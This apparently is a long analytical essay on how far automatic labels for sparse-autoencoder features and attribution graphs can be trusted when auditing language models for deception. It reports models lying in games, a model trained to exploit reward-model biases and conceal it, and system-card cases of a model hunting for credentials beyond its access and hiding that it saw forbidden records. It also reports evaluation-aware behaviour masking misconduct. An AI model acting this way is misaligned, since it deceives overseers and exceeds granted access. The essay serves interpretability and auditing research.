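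A second experiment tested whether features of this kind control lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues used a steering tool from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to turn more than 100 hand-picked features of Llama 3.3 70B up or down while the model played a version of the game about snails and slugs. Llama still falsely claimed to be a snail with the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at its lowest setting and at its highest. The tool seemed to work, since turning down a feature about bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

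The appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" to its maximum made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. No search for deception would have returned "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", but raising that feature produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.

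All of this evidence comes from a pilot study by independent researchers who had no computing budget, ran 2 to 30 trials per model, and call their results preliminary.

### Why the labelled features stayed silent

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that either the labels are inaccurate or the SAE has no feature for strategic lying, perhaps because the computation is spread across many parts of the model. Another possibility is that the labels are accurate and there was no reason to expect the features to fire.

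If one label in three misleads in some respect, and errors are independent, all four labels would mislead about one time in 80. Errors probably aren't independent, since similar software writes the labels from similar evidence, but four bad labels out of four would still be a lot. The full version of the prompt mentions deception by name several times, so features for the topic of deception should fire somewhere in it. Their failure to fire counts against the labels if the researchers measured the whole transcript, but not if they measured only what the model wrote, and the researchers don't say which they did.

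*Among us*, a study of models playing another game of hidden roles, is evidence against the idea that SAEs lack the relevant features. It found two SAE features that detected deception well. Probes trained for the study, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations directly, scored a randomly chosen deceptive statement above a randomly chosen honest one more than 95% of the time (an AUROC above 95%). The activations therefore contained the information, and the SAE had captured at least some of it. Gemma Scope may still lack such a feature, because it was trained on a different model. DeLeeuw and colleagues could have looked for one by ranking features on how well they separated lies from honest answers, but in the game they relied on labels.

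Automatic labels usually come from web passages, and web passages that involve deception mostly describe it, such as a novel's account of a betrayal or a report of a politician caught in a falsehood. When a model lies by claiming "I am a Liberal", the sentence doesn't mention deceit, so a feature that represents deception as a topic has no particular reason to fire. "Falsehoods in political speech" may still be an accurate label for that feature.

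Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing published with the model. It describes monitoring the model's training with features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. Researchers had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature fired only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. But some of the monitored features also responded to conduct. One labeled "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched a file system for the criteria that would decide its score, although the text was largely ordinary file commands. An auditor can't tell from a label like "strategic manipulation" whether the feature tracks the topic, the conduct or both.

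The expectation about steering may also be too simple. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it hadn't been given. When Anthropic turned down a feature called "unsafe and risky code", the model stopped searching and went about the task by ordinary means. Turning the feature up also reduced the searching, but because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In other transcripts, a moderate increase led to more misconduct and a larger one suppressed it. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the feature represents both the risky action and a sense that it is bad. *Among us* reports that its two good detectors of deception couldn't be used to make the model lie less. A feature can therefore be a good indicator of lying even if turning it up or down doesn't change whether the model lies.

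A mistaken expectation seems to me too strong a conclusion to draw from one pilot study, but it needs the fewest assumptions.

Two checks would help settle the matter. If the four features fire on newly written stories about deceit, their labels are accurate and the expectation was wrong. If no feature separates lies from honest answers in the same game, the SAE is missing what the auditor needs.

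### What difference ranking finds

DeLeeuw and colleagues used difference ranking on a separate task. They wrote 149 prompts that invited a Llama model to trade on insider information, sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade or refused, and ranked features by the absolute difference in mean activation between the two groups. The two kinds of response formed visibly separate clusters. The researchers credit this success to unlabelled activations and contrast it with the failure of the deception labels.

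The top features' labels were "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These labels were useful because they suggested a mundane explanation that the clusters had hidden. The ranking may have found only the trade itself, which anyone could see in the output. A response that carries out a trade contains an order with a quantity, and a refusal usually doesn't. Making a trade is also different from lying about it, so the experiment doesn't show that ranking detects deception where labels fail.

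Labels can also make a useful feature look irrelevant. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) looked for features that predict whether an AI agent needs to call an external tool, such as a search of company accounts. They selected the features that best separated steps that needed a tool from steps that didn't, and only then had a language model label a few of the best. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the labels for the top features included "numbers and numerical data" and "coordinates, measurements". In Gemma 3 27B, they included "punctuation, numbers, list sequences" and "high-freq common words, punctuation".

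An auditor who filters out features labeled as punctuation or common words, as many would, loses two of Gemma's five best features. Yet the GPT-OSS features mattered to the classifier built on them. Removing the top ten changed its output on 4 of 10 test steps, while removing random features had a negligible effect. This doesn't show that the features affect the model's own decision to call a tool, a question Tatsat and Shater leave to future work. The labels alone can't show whether requests that need a tool simply contain more numbers or the features respond to something more specific that the labels omit.

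The same researchers also ranked features by how well they predicted the risk of a tool call. Gemma's top five features for risk all had labels about passwords, logins or account security. These labels look like a much better match, partly because the researchers had counted actions involving authentication as high-risk.

Classifiers trained on the raw activations predicted both tool need and risk better than classifiers trained on the features, on held-out data from the same source. Tatsat and Shater keep the features because a person can inspect them when a warning needs explaining. That advantage depends on the quality of the labels, unless the person also reads the passages.

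### A model trained to please reward models

A more realistic test for an auditor is a model with an aim that is known to the test's designers but hidden from the auditor. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built such a model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly. Their model reproduces one that Anthropic made for an exercise in which human teams tried to discover what was wrong with it.

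The hidden aim concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained Llama on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with movie recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit those biases, and finally to deny doing so. After this last stage, automated questioning almost never got the model to admit the aim, even when the questioner already had that information.

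The researchers next tried an SAE that Goodfire had trained earlier on the original Llama. For every feature, they added up its activation on the token that opens the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in one training set, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. This method ranks features by activity, without a second condition for comparison. One of the 20, feature 30277, fired in ordinary conversations wherever the model exploited a bias, such as a country's population given in brackets, an unnecessary decimal, a movie recommendation and an encouragement to vote. It also fired on the invented documents.

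Sheshadri and colleagues introduce this as a feature "related to reinforcement learning", the kind of training that uses reward models. But in their own analysis of the original Llama, the feature fires on several unrelated things, mainly technical and scientific text such as chemistry terms, and also on material about machine learning and AI. An automatic label written from those passages would probably be something like "technical and scientific terminology". A search for "reward" or "sycophancy" might well miss it, and someone skimming a ranked list would have little reason to stop there.

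A feature's label may correctly describe what the feature did in the original model, but not what it does after training has given it another role. An auditor who uses an SAE and labels from a base model to study a modified version runs this risk with every feature.

The researchers also had an advantage over a real auditor because they knew the list of biases. They could easily see that populations, decimals and movie recommendations belonged together. Someone without the list would see a feature firing on seemingly unrelated tokens and would have to guess what they had in common. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, and say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team discover the hidden aim.

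### Forty-three features for concealment

An independent researcher followed this up by comparing 3,573 pairs of responses from the released training data. In each pair, one response concealed the hidden aim and the other confessed it. The researcher ran each response through the modified Llama, averaged the activations at layer 50, passed the average through the same Goodfire SAE, and tested all 65,536 features for a difference between the two kinds of response. Forty-three features met the p-value threshold of about 0.00000076, which is 0.05 divided by 65,536 to correct for the number of tests.

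The write-up describes all 43 features as more active during concealment, but the published code counts differences in either direction, so some may be more active during confession. One of the five features given as examples has a p-value of 0.0000045, which misses the threshold. Neither problem undermines the main result, since chance alone would hardly ever produce even one feature that met the threshold.

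A feature with a very small p-value can still be a poor detector, because with thousands of responses even a slight difference is statistically significant. The most significant feature listed, number 6725, has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, which is only a rough approximation for SAE features, that p-value means the feature would activate more strongly on the concealing response about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A combination of features might do much better, but the follow-up doesn't test one.

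The researcher wrote descriptions for two of the features after reading examples on which they fired strongly. The researcher named feature 6725 "Generic AI Self-Description" because it fires on phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to", and feature 53054 "Appreciative Deflection" because it fires on responses that praise the question and then move to generalities. Unlike the statistics, these descriptions show that both features may be tracking a style of writing. Honest assistants also praise questions and describe themselves in stock phrases, so an auditor who used either feature as an alarm could expect many false alarms.

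The evidence doesn't fully support the term "deflection", though. The term implies a purpose behind the wording, and the researcher acknowledges that without steering, the descriptions are only correlations. The model was also just reading a finished response, with no question before it. Sheshadri and colleagues had produced the concealing responses by instructing the model to lie, but the follow-up omitted that instruction. The activations therefore reflect how the model processes evasive text, which may differ from what happens when it decides to evade.

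Comparing the trained model with the original Llama shows what the descriptions leave out. When the original model read the same responses, feature 53054 still showed half of its difference (0.0200 against 0.0398), so much of that difference must come from the wording. Feature 6725 showed only about an eighth (0.0015 against 0.0122). Both models read the same words, so the description "Generic AI Self-Description" can't explain why training made feature 6725 so much more responsive to them. A third feature, 33404, has no description, but it may be the most interesting one for an auditor because it showed almost no difference in the original model and a clear one after training.

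### Feature findings in system cards

Audits of commercial models have used both the ranking method and labels. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares an early snapshot of the model with the final version and ranks features by how much their activation rose or fell on several sets of test prompts. Most of the labels came from an automated pipeline, and asterisks mark the ones that people overwrote. Some of the features whose activation rose most have puzzling labels, such as "Japanese characters and specific English words".

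Four features whose activation rose on tests of misbehaviour received most of the attention: "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a news report on the card, the features responded to a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. Anthropic treated them as possible signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model represents its situation as a test. None of the four labels mentions tests, so this was the researchers' further interpretation.

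They tested that interpretation by steering. They added six more features to the four, which they had found less systematically, such as by checking what was active when the model remarked that it was being tested. The six had labels like "Living in a simulation or dream" and "Lessons or tests from fate or God". They also built four unlabeled directions by subtracting the activations for one prompt, such as "The following is a real scenario", from those for its opposite.

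The main test used 100 invented scenarios that offered the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. Without intervention, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in more than 80 of them and never misbehaved. Suppressing any one of the 14 directions made it mention tests significantly less often. Suppressing some of them also led it to misbehave, typically in 0% to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8% to 9%. Suppressing ten random features of the same strength had a smaller effect on mentions of testing and caused no misbehaviour.

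The random features make it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. The strongest directions produced eight or nine cases in 100, compared with none in about 1,000, which is a substantial difference, although the scenarios were the same each time. For a direction that produced one or two cases, chance is hard to rule out. The effect also depended heavily on the test, shrinking to a few percent on prompts about sabotaging research and disappearing on prompts about financial crime.

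Steering of this kind tests whether a feature influences behaviour, not whether its label is right. A feature for unusual emails might have had the same effect as one for "Fake or suspicious content". The label matters more for another objection, which Anthropic itself raises. A feature might combine awareness of tests with a tendency to behave ethically, and suppressing it would then cause misbehaviour directly. Anthropic considers this less likely because nothing in the features' visualisations suggests that they encode ethics. That answer depends on how well people have interpreted the features, and the incomplete labels described in the previous section are a reason for caution.

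The card also reports two features that became less active during training, one that responds to "mystical" and often harmful AI personas and another that responds to attempts to manipulate a model with descriptions of misaligned AIs. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of genuine improvement. This interpretation has less support because the steering experiments on evaluation awareness didn't include either feature. If the final model wrote less text in the style of those personas, a feature that responds to such text would become less active whether or not the model had improved.

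For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic began with a list of concepts. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of contrasting texts for each concept and picked the features that distinguished them, and researchers added other features they had noticed in individual transcripts. Both methods select features by their activity, so they don't depend on searching labels. Software then flagged any training transcript on which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. The description of this pipeline doesn't specify who or what wrote the feature names, but the card shows top-activating examples and promoted tokens beside many of them, so a reader can check those names against some evidence. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, adds that Anthropic identified causally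 important features from gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would alter the output.

One conclusion in the card is based on features that didn't fire. Researchers had told the model not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer to its task. It then concealed this. No concerning feature was active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes to suggest that the search was an accident. That may be right, but features sometimes fail to fire on text that fits their label, and a feature that tracked the intention might have had an innocuous label. The evidence that the model knew afterwards that it had seen the answer is stronger, because features for cheating and privileged information fired and a separate tool for describing activations produced a similar description.

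In its investigation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared how much features changed during the later stages of training with how much steering them affected misconduct, and had difficulty finding a clear correlation. The effect of a single feature often changed during training. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data for key phrases was a better guide to a behaviour's origin. A large change in activation is a good reason to examine a feature, but an auditor who examines only the features that changed most may miss the ones that matter to the behaviour.

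## Reading an attribution graph through its labels

To learn how a suspicious feature affected a particular answer, an investigator can build an attribution graph, which traces the model's computation on one prompt. The method comes from Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software that builds these graphs, and Neuronpedia offers it in the browser. The method's early steps are pure calculation, and investigators use labels later, when they have to explain what the numbered features in the graph represent.

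### Computing the graph

The software first replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders. These imitate the MLPs imperfectly, so the graph also contains error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The software then freezes the model's attention patterns, which set how much information each token takes from earlier tokens, along with the factors that rescale activations between layers. With the errors included, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt, and one feature's direct effect on another becomes a multiplication:

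$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

Here a_s is the activation of the earlier feature s, and w is how much each unit of that activation changes the input to the later feature t. w includes every path that doesn't pass through another feature, including paths through attention from one token to another. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.

By default, circuit-tracer works backwards from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller number already covers 95% of the probability. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software then prunes the graph by ranking nodes on their total influence over those tokens. It takes the absolute value of each edge, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and adds up the paths of every length:

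$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

N is the table of rescaled edges, I is the identity matrix, and the strength of a path is the product of its edges. In an invented example, a Dallas feature supplies 0.6 of the input to a Texas feature, which supplies 0.5 of the input to the answer "Austin". The Dallas feature also supplies 0.1 of the answer's input directly, so its influence on the answer is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. The software keeps the most influential nodes until they account for a user-chosen share of the total influence. Ameisen and colleagues typically removed nine in ten nodes this way and lost about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.

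The ranking, like the edge weights, doesn't use labels, so a wrong label can't remove a node. But because the ranking uses absolute values, a node that pushes against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it. Even when a surviving node has a plausible label, readers need to check the sign of its edges before concluding that the node supported the answer.

### Turning the graph into an account

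When people run circuit-tracer locally, the interface shows each feature's top-activating examples and promoted tokens, and they write the labels themselves. Neuronpedia's version also supplies labels generated by a language model. How people interpret the graph depends on these labels, because two people looking at the same edges with different labels would describe different computations.

The user next selects the important nodes and groups those with similar functions into supernodes. The groups depend on labels to the extent that the user relied on them to judge function. Moving a feature to another group leaves the underlying edges unchanged but changes the simplified diagram, which is the part most readers look at.

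The last step is to test the groups by intervention. The user picks a feature at a given layer and token, sets a new value for its activation, and sees how the model's output changes. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports that Neuronpedia's graph interface has supported this since August 2025. The measured output doesn't depend on the feature's label, but labels often determine which features people test.

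Hanna and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on Gemma 2 2B with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Working by hand, they found a group of features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. When they replaced Dallas with Oakland, the new graph had features for California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, multiplied the Texas features by −4, and set the California features to ten times their original value. On a slightly reworded prompt, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

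If Hanna and colleagues had called the two sets of features "group 1" and "group 2", the swap would have produced the same numbers and still shown that these features influence which capital the model names. But their claim that the model first works out the state and then recalls its capital also requires that the groups represent Texas and California.

A different kind of graph, built from neurons instead of transcoder features, supports that claim. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same city-state-capital task in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and could steer them to change the output. The Texas step is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one set of transcoders.

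A summary that lists only the labelled groups in order can leave out part of the computation, even if every label is correct. *The circuits research landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by researchers from five organisations, describes a Gemma graph for a similar Dallas prompt. Activity passed from "Texas" features to "Say Austin" features, but there were also shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin, which the summary "Dallas, Texas, Austin" would omit.

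### Six labels from a Dallas graph

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) published six automatic labels from Gemma 2 2B's graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They pruned this graph, their main example, to 42 features. For each feature, GPT-5 mini received five activating texts, the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and the prompt. The researchers then checked the labels against the same kinds of evidence.

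| Label | What the human check found | What remains unclear on this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (state) | Texts about Texas locations, mostly the word "Texas" | Whether it represents the state or any place in Texas |
| Dallas (city) | Mostly "Dallas", more weakly Texas and its counties | Whether it already carries information about the state |
| capital (economics) | The word "capital" in economic and social contexts | Whether the financial meaning matters |
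| City / city-list | Many cities, from New York to Mumbai | Whether it responds to Dallas or helps prepare the answer |
| say capital city | Often prepositions, followed mostly by locations or capitals | Whether it favours capitals or any place name |
| say "governor" | Promotes forms of "governor" and "govern" | Why it influences an answer that isn't "governor" |

The label "capital (economics)" is a good summary of the texts that activate its feature, but the prompt is about a seat of government. Someone reading the graph might conclude that the model confused the two meanings, or might discard the node as noise. More likely, the feature responds to the word "capital" in many settings, and economic texts happen to activate it most strongly.

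The label could also be right, even here. The model processes text from left to right, so when it reaches "capital" the only earlier word is "The". The sentence could still be about a company raising money, so it would make sense for the model to represent both meanings. A reader would have to follow the feature's outgoing edges to find out what it contributes. If it feeds the features that promote capital cities, its role on this prompt is to pass on the word "capital", whatever it does in financial news.

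Patel and colleagues anticipated this problem. They instruct the language model that names the groups to prefer names like "capital (general)" to "economic capital" when a feature reflects another meaning of a word in the prompt. The broader name avoids suggesting that finance played a part in the answer, but it also hides evidence that another meaning may have been active. That evidence could matter when investigating why a model misread an ambiguous request.

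The "governor" label accurately describes which token the feature promotes, but the model answers "Austin". The feature fires on state names and texts about state officials, so perhaps it also passes on the information that the sentence concerns a US state, or it might instead support a competing answer. A reader who takes "say governor" literally will think that the model was preparing to name an official.

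The short labels also make the intermediate step look tidier than it is. "Texas (state)" responds to place names in Texas, and "Dallas (city)" responds weakly to the rest of the state. The features overlap, even though an arrow from a Dallas box to a Texas box suggests that the model moves from one concept to another. Hanna and colleagues' swap is evidence that their Texas features carry the information that selects the capital, but it doesn't settle whether those features represent the state itself or a looser association with Texas.

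### One feature in several roles

A label describes a feature, but a node in the graph is a feature on a particular token. The annotated Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues link to on Neuronpedia contains feature 15589 of layer 20 twice, once on "Dallas" and once on the final word, "is". They put only the first node in their Texas group. Both nodes have the same automatic label, so a reader has to look at each node's position and connections in the graph to understand the difference.

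Ameisen and colleagues give an example of how much a feature's role in a prompt can differ from its general meaning. They asked a small model to complete the acronym for an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features fired on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter mattered, and all three features promoted the same later features. The researchers therefore grouped them, even though an accurate label for any of the three would be about the word "digital" and wouldn't mention its first letter.

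A feature can belong in a group even when its label describes something unrelated. In a graph explaining why the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the Michael Jordan group includes a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on the player's name. An explainer shown its top-activating examples would probably label it as a synergy feature. An investigator who filtered the graph by label would then drop a feature that contributes to the answer.

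### Labels that take account of the next token

Neuronpedia introduced its newer labelling method alongside the graphs in June 2025. Attribution graphs made the weaknesses of the older labels more obvious, because many of the nodes closest to the answer are output features. If a feature fires on "is" and promotes city names, a label based only on the activating token would be something like "the word 'is'". That label would be accurate, but a reader would see only grammatical features between Texas and Austin in the graph.

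The new method avoids this by also using the promoted and following tokens, which lead to labels of the form "say X", such as the earlier "say 8". Lin also wanted labels short enough to read in a crowded graph, so the instructions list padding phrases to avoid, and software trims the result. In one case, the label "sounds" replaced a partly inaccurate 23-word description.

When Lin introduced the method, Neuronpedia had applied it only to the transcoders for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last ten of the model's 26 layers, where most output features are. For those layers, it became the default for the labels shown when a user hovers over a node. Hanna and colleagues grouped 19 feature nodes in the linked Dallas graph, and 11 of them are in earlier layers. A reader hovering over these nodes at the time would presumably have seen a mixture of old and new labels, written from different evidence.

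The linked graph also seems to contain feature 5943 in layer 21, Lin's example of a feature whose top promoted tokens were all cities. The new method labelled it "cities". In the Dallas graph, the feature fires on the final "is", and Hanna and colleagues put it in a group called "capital cities / say a capital city". The group name shows that the feature helps prepare the answer, but a reader who saw only the label "cities" could easily think it was responding to Dallas.

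A "say X" label can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completed with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active on only some of the prompts, so each was more specific than its label. This matters little when reading a graph of one prompt, but the same feature often won't explain the model's next "during".

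Patel and colleagues tell their explainer to use "say" in a label only if the same word or kind of word consistently follows the activating token. The explainer also sees the prompt behind the graph. It is told to use the prompt only to resolve ambiguity, but seeing it may still bias labels towards the expected answer. The feature labelled "say capital city" often fires on prepositions before places of all kinds, although many of the tokens it promotes are capitals. Hanna and colleagues' graph has a group called "preposition followed by place name", which would describe much of the same behaviour. That name is more cautious because it implies only that the model expects a place, while "say capital city" implies that the model has already narrowed its answer to capitals.

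### Labelling by hand

Ameisen and colleagues labelled the features in their graphs manually. They sometimes began with an automatic label but generally found human labels more reliable, although they give no figures for the difference. The easiest features to label were those in early layers that respond to particular words and those in late layers that promote particular words. Features in the middle layers were more abstract. For these, the researchers looked at the texts that activated them, the tokens they promoted or suppressed, and sometimes the other features they were connected to.

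Looking at a feature's connections helps a person recognise a role that the activating texts alone wouldn't reveal, but it also risks circular reasoning. If someone labels a feature "Texas" partly because it connects Dallas to Austin, the label is no longer independent evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step to reach Austin. That claim then depends more on evidence from interventions.

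Patel and colleagues, citing Anthropic's work, say that fully annotating one graph takes one to two hours. For their heavily pruned Dallas graph, which has 42 features, that would allow about one and a half to three minutes per feature. Their less pruned graphs average about 585 features, which would leave 6 to 12 seconds each, too little to read the evidence properly. These comparisons are rough because the estimate comes from work on other graphs, but they suggest why someone working on a large graph would rely on the labels for most nodes, and why researchers want to automate the grouping.

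### A label that changed on closer inspection

No one seems to have published a case in which a wrong label forced researchers to reinterpret a finished attribution graph. Such cases may well have occurred, since people correct labels while they work on a graph and rarely record the earlier versions. The closest example is from Ameisen and colleagues' study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

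The researchers first labelled features by reading ordinary texts that activated them. One feature fired in places where a number ending in 5 came next, so they took it to represent a sum ending in 5. They later plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. This feature fired when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, so it represented that pair of final digits, which always gives a sum ending in 5.

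The correction changes the account of the computation. Under the first label, the model seems to go directly from the two numbers to the last digit of their sum. Under the second, there is an intermediate step that works like an entry in a table of sums, and later features combine many such entries. The mathematics of a transcoder supports the second account. Before the final threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so for any feature with input f,

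$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If a feature fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left-hand side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can recognise every sum of 5 in a single step from the two numbers.

Testing only on 36 + 59 might not have exposed the mistake. Both labels predict that the feature will fire on that prompt and favour answers ending in 5, so under either label, suppressing it should disrupt the model's prediction of the last digit. A prompt such as 32 + 63 distinguishes the labels, because the sum ends in 5 but neither number ends in 6 or 9. Ameisen and colleagues also struggled to distinguish features that tracked the size of a sum with different precision. They remark that the problem must be much worse for features related to refusal, where nobody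 can plot every possible input.

### What correct labels can't supply

Even the corrected label may describe the transcoder better than the model. Lindsey and colleagues point to other research suggesting that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show lookup features instead, possibly because transcoder training preserves information but not the geometry in which the model stores it.

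A similar doubt applies to rhyme. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as a feature for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into pieces, and better labels for the features wouldn't settle the question.

A graph of a single prompt can show how the model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds in general. Likewise, the Dallas graph can't show how the model stores facts about state capitals. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention or other methods. Anthropic wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

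Error nodes leave other gaps, and Lindsey and colleagues report that these are often large enough to block the important paths. Ameisen and colleagues had this problem with an attempted jailbreak that asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active in the graph. But almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what in the request had triggered the refusal.

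An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can leave out the main step of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributed the answer "B" largely to a feature that fires on text following "(b)". The feature's label is accurate, but it doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as the right date, which depended on the attention patterns. Neuronpedia has since added graphs for a small Qwen model that include separate nodes for attention, each with its own page of evidence.

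## Grouping and naming graph nodes with a language model

Grouping the nodes of an attribution graph and naming the groups by hand is slow, and three recent pipelines automate the work. They differ widely in how much they depend on single-feature labels. Patel and colleagues group features by their labels alone. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group nodes by measuring what each one responds to and promotes, and use language models only to describe the finished groups. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, name each feature after a word in a handful of test prompts and don't use written labels.

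### Grouping from labels alone

GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, does all the labelling and grouping in Patel and colleagues' pipeline. It first labels every feature in the pruned graph, as in the Dallas example of the previous section. It then groups the features in three phases:

1. It reads the labels of the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups, and either assigns each feature to a group or leaves it ungrouped.
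2. It reads the remaining labels in batches of 50 and assigns each feature to an existing group, to no group or, rarely, to a new one.
3. It reviews the result, drops groups that seem irrelevant to the prompt, merges equivalent ones, rewrites unclear names and moves features that look misplaced.

In every phase, GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the three most likely next tokens. It doesn't get the activating passages again, or the layer and token where a feature fired, or the edges of the graph. The prompt is the only input that might help it detect a wrong label.

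The pipeline costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

Patel and colleagues compared automatic grouping with human grouping on 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated by hand. For each group, human or automatic, a language model wrote a description by summarising the labels of the group's features. A scorer then used the description in two tests. In feature detection, it had to pick the one feature label out of ten that belonged to the group. In text detection, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated the group's features.

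| Groups | Features grouped per graph | Feature detection (%) | Text detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 66.6 | 81.8 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 88.5 | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 93.4 | 83.2 |
| Random groups | – | 22.1 | 54.7 |
| Guessing | – | 10 | 50 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the automatic groups are as interpretable as the human ones, or slightly more so.

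### Scores that compare labels with labels

The feature detection result is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the scorer only matches a group's description, which is a summary of labels, to another label. The pipeline formed its groups by sorting those same labels, so the groups are almost certain to look consistent on this test.

Suppose a feature for Texas is wrongly labeled "prairie wildlife". The pipeline puts it in a wildlife group, and the scorer matches it to that group and gives the pipeline full marks. A person who reads the passages and puts the feature with the other Texas features will probably lose the point. This also happens when a person groups features by their role in the prompt, as Ameisen and colleagues did with their three "digital" features.

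Text detection uses real passages, so it can expose a wrong label. On that test, the pipeline had no advantage at a similar group size (81.7% against 81.8%). With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the scorer, the human groups did slightly better than the full pipeline (72.0% against 70.9%). Neither test used the names people gave their groups, so we can't judge from this comparison whether human names are better.

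The jump in feature detection from 82% to 93% probably has another cause. The wrong options in each question come from the ungrouped features of the same graph. When the pipeline considers only the top 200 features, the other 385 or so presumably count as ungrouped, even if they are relevant. The full pipeline groups about 119 more features, which would have made up roughly 24% of the earlier pool of wrong options. With eight groups of equal size, about a quarter of the questions would then include a supposedly wrong option that belonged to the group. If the scorer picked that option half the time, the score would fall by about 12 points, close to the actual 11-point difference. This is a rough estimate, but it shows how the score could rise without any group becoming more accurate.

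### A "Texas" group in 97 graphs of 100

For their second test, which has a known answer, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. In 97 of the graphs, the pipeline produced a group for the right state or country. In two others, the relevant feature was in the graph but the pipeline did not put it in any group. In the last one, no such feature remained after pruning.

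A graph counted as a success if the name of a group matched the expected place. GPT-5 mini is given the prompt at every stage and was surely trained on the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so it could call a feature for southern cities "Texas" for that reason alone. To prevent this, the researchers instructed it to take group names only from the labels, but they didn't measure how well it complies.

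They also didn't run a control with shuffled labels, in which each feature gets the label of another feature from the same graph, but this would hardly have changed the count of 97. GPT-5 mini would receive almost the same list of labels and propose almost the same names, so a "Texas" group would still appear, but with the wrong features in it. The count measures whether the graph contains at least one label that suggests the expected name, so it could stay high even if many labels were wrong. To measure how much the prompt contributes, one could give GPT-5 mini the Dallas prompt with labels from an Oakland graph and count how often it still proposes "Texas".

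An intervention gives better evidence that the right features are in the groups. When Patel and colleagues set the features in the intermediate group to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell, and when they doubled them, it rose. This happened both on prompts the model had answered correctly and on those it had answered incorrectly. A group with shuffled labels would probably have failed this check. But features for "Dallas" or "capital" also support the answer and might well have passed, so the check doesn't establish that "Texas" is the right name.

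### How a mislabelled node disappears

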